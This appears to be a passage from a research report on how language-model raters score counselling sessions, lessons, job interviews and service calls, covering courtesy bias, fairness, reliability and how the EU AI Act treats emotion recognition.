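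People speaking a second language face the same problem. In Uehara's recordings, the less fluent speakers spent more of their time pausing (a correlation of −0.715). Uehara also checked whether the formula worked equally well for speakers of different first languages, but each group had at most 20 people and the results were too uncertain to interpret. Hallmen and André had too little information about their speakers to check this.

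A test for overcorrection would need cases in which the score should not fall. Researchers could take a session in which the client disappears for ten minutes and add a note from the platform that the connection had failed. Such a note would be better than an excuse from the client, because a model that accepted the excuse might just be responding to polite wording again. A good rater would lower the score a little for the unexplained absence and restore it when the note appeared.

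## Scoring systems in use

Trusting polite words and overreacting to silence are both more serious errors when a score affects someone's job, education or care. The studies in this section document other faults. None measured how often a system in use overrated people who were polite but had stopped taking part, so the effects of that error in each setting are inferred.

### Comparing counsellors

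Li and colleagues ran CARE on 2,236 sessions from ClientBehavior, another collection of Chinese online counselling, and compared the average scores of the three counsellors with the most sessions, at least 165 each. Counsellor A did best on the bond, with an average above 4, and Counsellor C did best on goals. Counsellor B was below the overall average on all three components.

The comparison relies on CARE's scores alone. With so many sessions, random errors mostly cancel out. At CARE's level of error for the bond, an average over 165 sessions would be uncertain by only about 0.07 points if the errors were independent. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects one counsellor's clients more than another's. Suppose that clients would give two counsellors the same average rating, that 20% of one counsellor's sessions and 5% of the other's involve a polite but withdrawn client, and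 that CARE overrates these sessions by 1.5 points. The first counsellor would then come out 0.23 points ahead. (These figures are invented.)

This error would favour counsellors whose clients hide their dissatisfaction. Counsellors who encourage clients to voice complaints could score lower, because the complaints would appear in the transcript. Withdrawn clients would lose out too, because a high score gives supervisors no reason to review their sessions. Li and colleagues don't report whether CARE ranks counsellors in the same order as clients do, although they could check this with the nine counsellors in their original collection.

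They also used CARE's rationales to suggest how Counsellor B could improve. For B's sessions that scored 2 or lower, the rationales described vague goals, mechanical replies, too many "mm-hmm" responses and failed attempts to repair the relationship when clients expressed dissatisfaction. Some of these criticisms may be fair, but the one about "mm-hmm" needs checking, since Qi found that model raters undervalued counsellors' brief replies.

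This method can only find problems in sessions that CARE scored low. The printed rationales for poor alliances all quote clients who objected in words. One client said "I have a lot of anger towards you", and another asked "Shouldn't you be better and have more ideas?" CARE gave the sleeping client's bond 4.25, so the researchers would probably not have examined a similar session, and the counsellor would have received no advice about it.

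Li and colleagues also had labels for the counsellor's strategies and the client's reactions in 300 of the sessions. CARE's scores were lower when clients reacted negatively to support, and higher when they reacted positively to a challenge. Positive reactions to support made no clear difference, which is some evidence that pleasant exchanges don't always raise the score. But the analysis shows what CARE's scores vary with, which may differ from what clients felt, and a client who has gone silent gives no reaction to label.

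Li and colleagues describe CARE as an additional tool for counsellors and advise caution in using its scores. They plan to add live feedback but report no case in which a score affected a counsellor's job or a client's care.

### Rating therapists' technique

Some platforms rate the therapist's technique instead of the relationship. One of them processed 4,268 recorded sessions at an American university's counselling centre between 2017 and 2020, before today's language models. It transcribed each session, sorted the therapist's remarks into types such as open questions and reflections, and rated qualities such as empathy. The resulting report could be used by therapists to assess themselves and by supervisors in training.

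The platform's developers don't claim that it measures client engagement, so a therapist could get good ratings for a session in which the client had stopped taking part. However, the platform's report also shows how much of the time each person spoke. This is a direct measure of conduct, and it would alert a supervisor to a client who had hardly said anything.

### Rating teachers

American public schools rate lessons to help teachers improve and for formal evaluations with serious consequences. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examined whether language models could help with these ratings. The lessons came from about 300 fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics classrooms. Trained human raters had watched the lessons on video, but the models received only transcripts.

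Hardy trained one group of small models on the human ratings. The other group was GPT models that two other researchers prompted in 2023, without that training. The table shows how well each group's scores correlated with those of a randomly chosen human rater. It also shows their generalisability, which is roughly the share of score variation that comes from lasting differences between teachers rather than differences between lessons or raters.

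| Quality rated | Correlation: humans | Correlation: trained models | Correlation: GPT | Generalisability: humans | Generalisability: trained models | Generalisability: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Precise mathematical language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Response to pupils' errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
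| Pupils' questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The trained models look better than people on correlation, the more common measure. But their scores for explanations didn't reflect lasting differences between teachers, while the human scores reflected them slightly. Hardy suggests that the models learned patterns of speech that accompany high ratings but aren't specific to good explanations.

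CARE appears to rely on "sorry" and "thanks", which could be a similar fault, since people may often say thanks when the bond is good but also when it isn't. Hardy didn't identify the patterns of speech, though, so we don't know whether courtesy was among them.

A model that rewards particular ways of speaking may also be unfair to people who speak differently. On three of the four qualities, the GPT models were less fair than the human raters in how they scored Black and White teachers. Hardy suggests that the GPT models may have been less familiar with African-American English. The trained models did better on all four qualities, but they were all biased against Black teachers on another quality, which human raters also struggled to identify.

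Hardy also estimated the effect of combining a model's ratings with those of a person who observed 15 minutes of each lesson. Adding the GPT ratings would make the result less reliable than the observer's ratings alone. Adding three trained models could improve reliability for some qualities. In the best case, one administrator observing two lessons with the models would be as reliable as two administrators observing five lessons each, at 80% lower cost.

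These are calculations from existing ratings, so they don't document harm or savings in any school. Newer models may do better than GPT models from 2023. Hardy advises schools not to use either group of models as they stand, even with a person checking the ratings.

### Scoring job interviews

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) cites an estimate that almost all of the largest American companies use AI somewhere in recruitment. The estimate includes sorting applications, so it doesn't show how many companies use models to score interviews. The paper tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten written answers to common interview questions, such as how the applicant had dealt with a conflict. The answers came from a popular online guide for applicants.

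The prompt instructed the model to act as an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon hiring a mid-level or senior software engineer. The model wrote feedback and then chose one of five ratings.

| Rating | Share of the 4,600 ratings |
|---|---|
| No Hire | 0.0% |
| Leaning No Hire | 14.0% |
| Leaning Hire | 77.2% |
| Hire | 8.4% |
| Strong Hire | 0.4% |

The researchers calculate that these ratings vary about as much as if the models had used only two categories equally often. They call this a collapse of the scale, but ten polished sample answers may not deserve a wide range of ratings, and no human interviewers rated them for comparison. The percentages mostly reflect the cheaper models, which supplied up to 50 ratings of each answer in each hiring scenario, compared with ten from the most expensive models. The cheaper models also gave higher ratings on average.

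GPT-5.4-pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers "Leaning Hire" every time. An applicant's result could therefore depend on which model the employer had bought.

The paper's claim that identical answers received ratings two grades apart is less convincing, because the answers were different. One was an applicant's self-introduction and the other was about not knowing something, so the ratings may differ because one answer was better.

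The benchmark didn't test courtesy or conduct, and a written answer can't show that an applicant arrived late or lost interest. If a model did rate applicants favorably for polite wording, a narrow range of ratings would make the error harder to notice. An employer who saw "Leaning Hire" beside nearly every name would have little reason to question that rating for a courteous applicant who had barely tried.

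### Scoring customer service

Courtesy could mislead a model that estimates customer satisfaction from call transcripts. Customers often thank an agent who hasn't solved their problem, and someone who has given up may end the call politely. The research covered here doesn't show how often courtesy misleads models. Züfle and colleagues, for example, didn't test whether polite customers misled the models that scored the airline calls in their study.

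Budapest Bank used software to analyse emotions in the voices of employees and customers. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that this broke data protection law and ordered the bank to stop, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The case concerned privacy and employees' weak position, not whether the software mistook courtesy for satisfaction.

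### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also covers job applicants. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* limit this ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. These include voice, facial expressions, posture and way of typing. The ban's own wording doesn't mention voices, faces or text. The table gives some of the guidelines' examples.

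| Use | Banned? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger through their voices | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger through their voices | No |
| An employer uses emotion recognition in recruitment | Yes |
| A school uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention | Yes |
| Software infers emotions from an article's text to describe its tone | No |

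As an exception, a call centre may use emotion recognition to train employees, provided that the results don't reach the personnel department or affect promotion.

The ban therefore favours text-only scoring over scoring from voice or video. The rule allows an employer to have a model judge an applicant's enthusiasm from written answers, but not from the applicant's voice. This leaves the model with the kind of evidence that CARE seems to have overvalued, without some of the evidence that might correct it. The loss may be small for now, because adding sound to a transcript has helped some models and hurt others. The Act also cites serious doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition.

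Employers and schools can still consider conduct. A record that an applicant joined ten minutes late or left two questions unanswered is neither an emotion nor biometric data in any obvious sense. Reply times are less clear. Inferring boredom from typing rhythm would fall under the ban, but the delay before a message arrives is a different measurement.

It is also less clear how the ban applies to transcripts of speech than to the article in the guidelines' example, because software has to process the speaker's voice to produce a transcript. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it uncertain whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice decides the final interpretation.

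Counselling clients are usually neither employees nor students of the service they use, so the ban would rarely protect them. Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover still counts as "high-risk", a category with extra legal obligations.

Text-only scoring can also be high-risk. Draft guidelines put tools that score job applicants or evaluate workers' performance in this category, even if a person makes the final decision, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace*. But the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations, which now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that aren't part of another product, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The delay includes AI used in employment and education, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*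 (2026), but the existing bans remain in force, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Until then, a company that scores workers from text alone avoids the ban on emotion recognition and doesn't have to meet the high-risk obligations, though it must still follow data protection law.

### Screening 1,000 sessions

A screening tool could fail withdrawn clients while appearing to work fairly well. In an invented example, a counselling service has a model screen 1,000 sessions, 50 of which involve a failing relationship. The model flags 30 of these 50 sessions (60%) and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10%).

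Suppose clients complain openly in 30 of the failing relationships and are polite but withdrawn in the other 20. The model detects 80% of the first group and 30% of the second.

| Sessions | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing, client complains openly | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Failing, client polite but withdrawn | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Sound relationship | 950 | 95 | 855 |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

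Polite, withdrawn clients account for 40% of the failing relationships but 70% of the ones the system misses. A service that knew only the overall detection rate of 60% would not notice that the system misses these clients more often than others.

The model would still be useful for deciding which sessions to review. Supervisors who reviewed the 125 flagged sessions would find 30 failing relationships, while 125 sessions chosen at random would contain about six. But a supervisor might wrongly take the absence of a flag as proof that a relationship is not failing.

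Screening more sessions from the same client may not help much. If the model's errors were independent, the chance of missing a withdrawn client in all of ten sessions would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But if the client is always polite, the model may make the same error each time, and the chance would stay much closer to 70%.

The service could also flag every session in which the client leaves a question unanswered. Suppose this finds seven of the 14 missed clients who are polite but withdrawn, and adds 57 false alarms. The overall detection rate would rise from 60% to 74%, and supervisors would review about eight more false alarms for each additional failing relationship they found.
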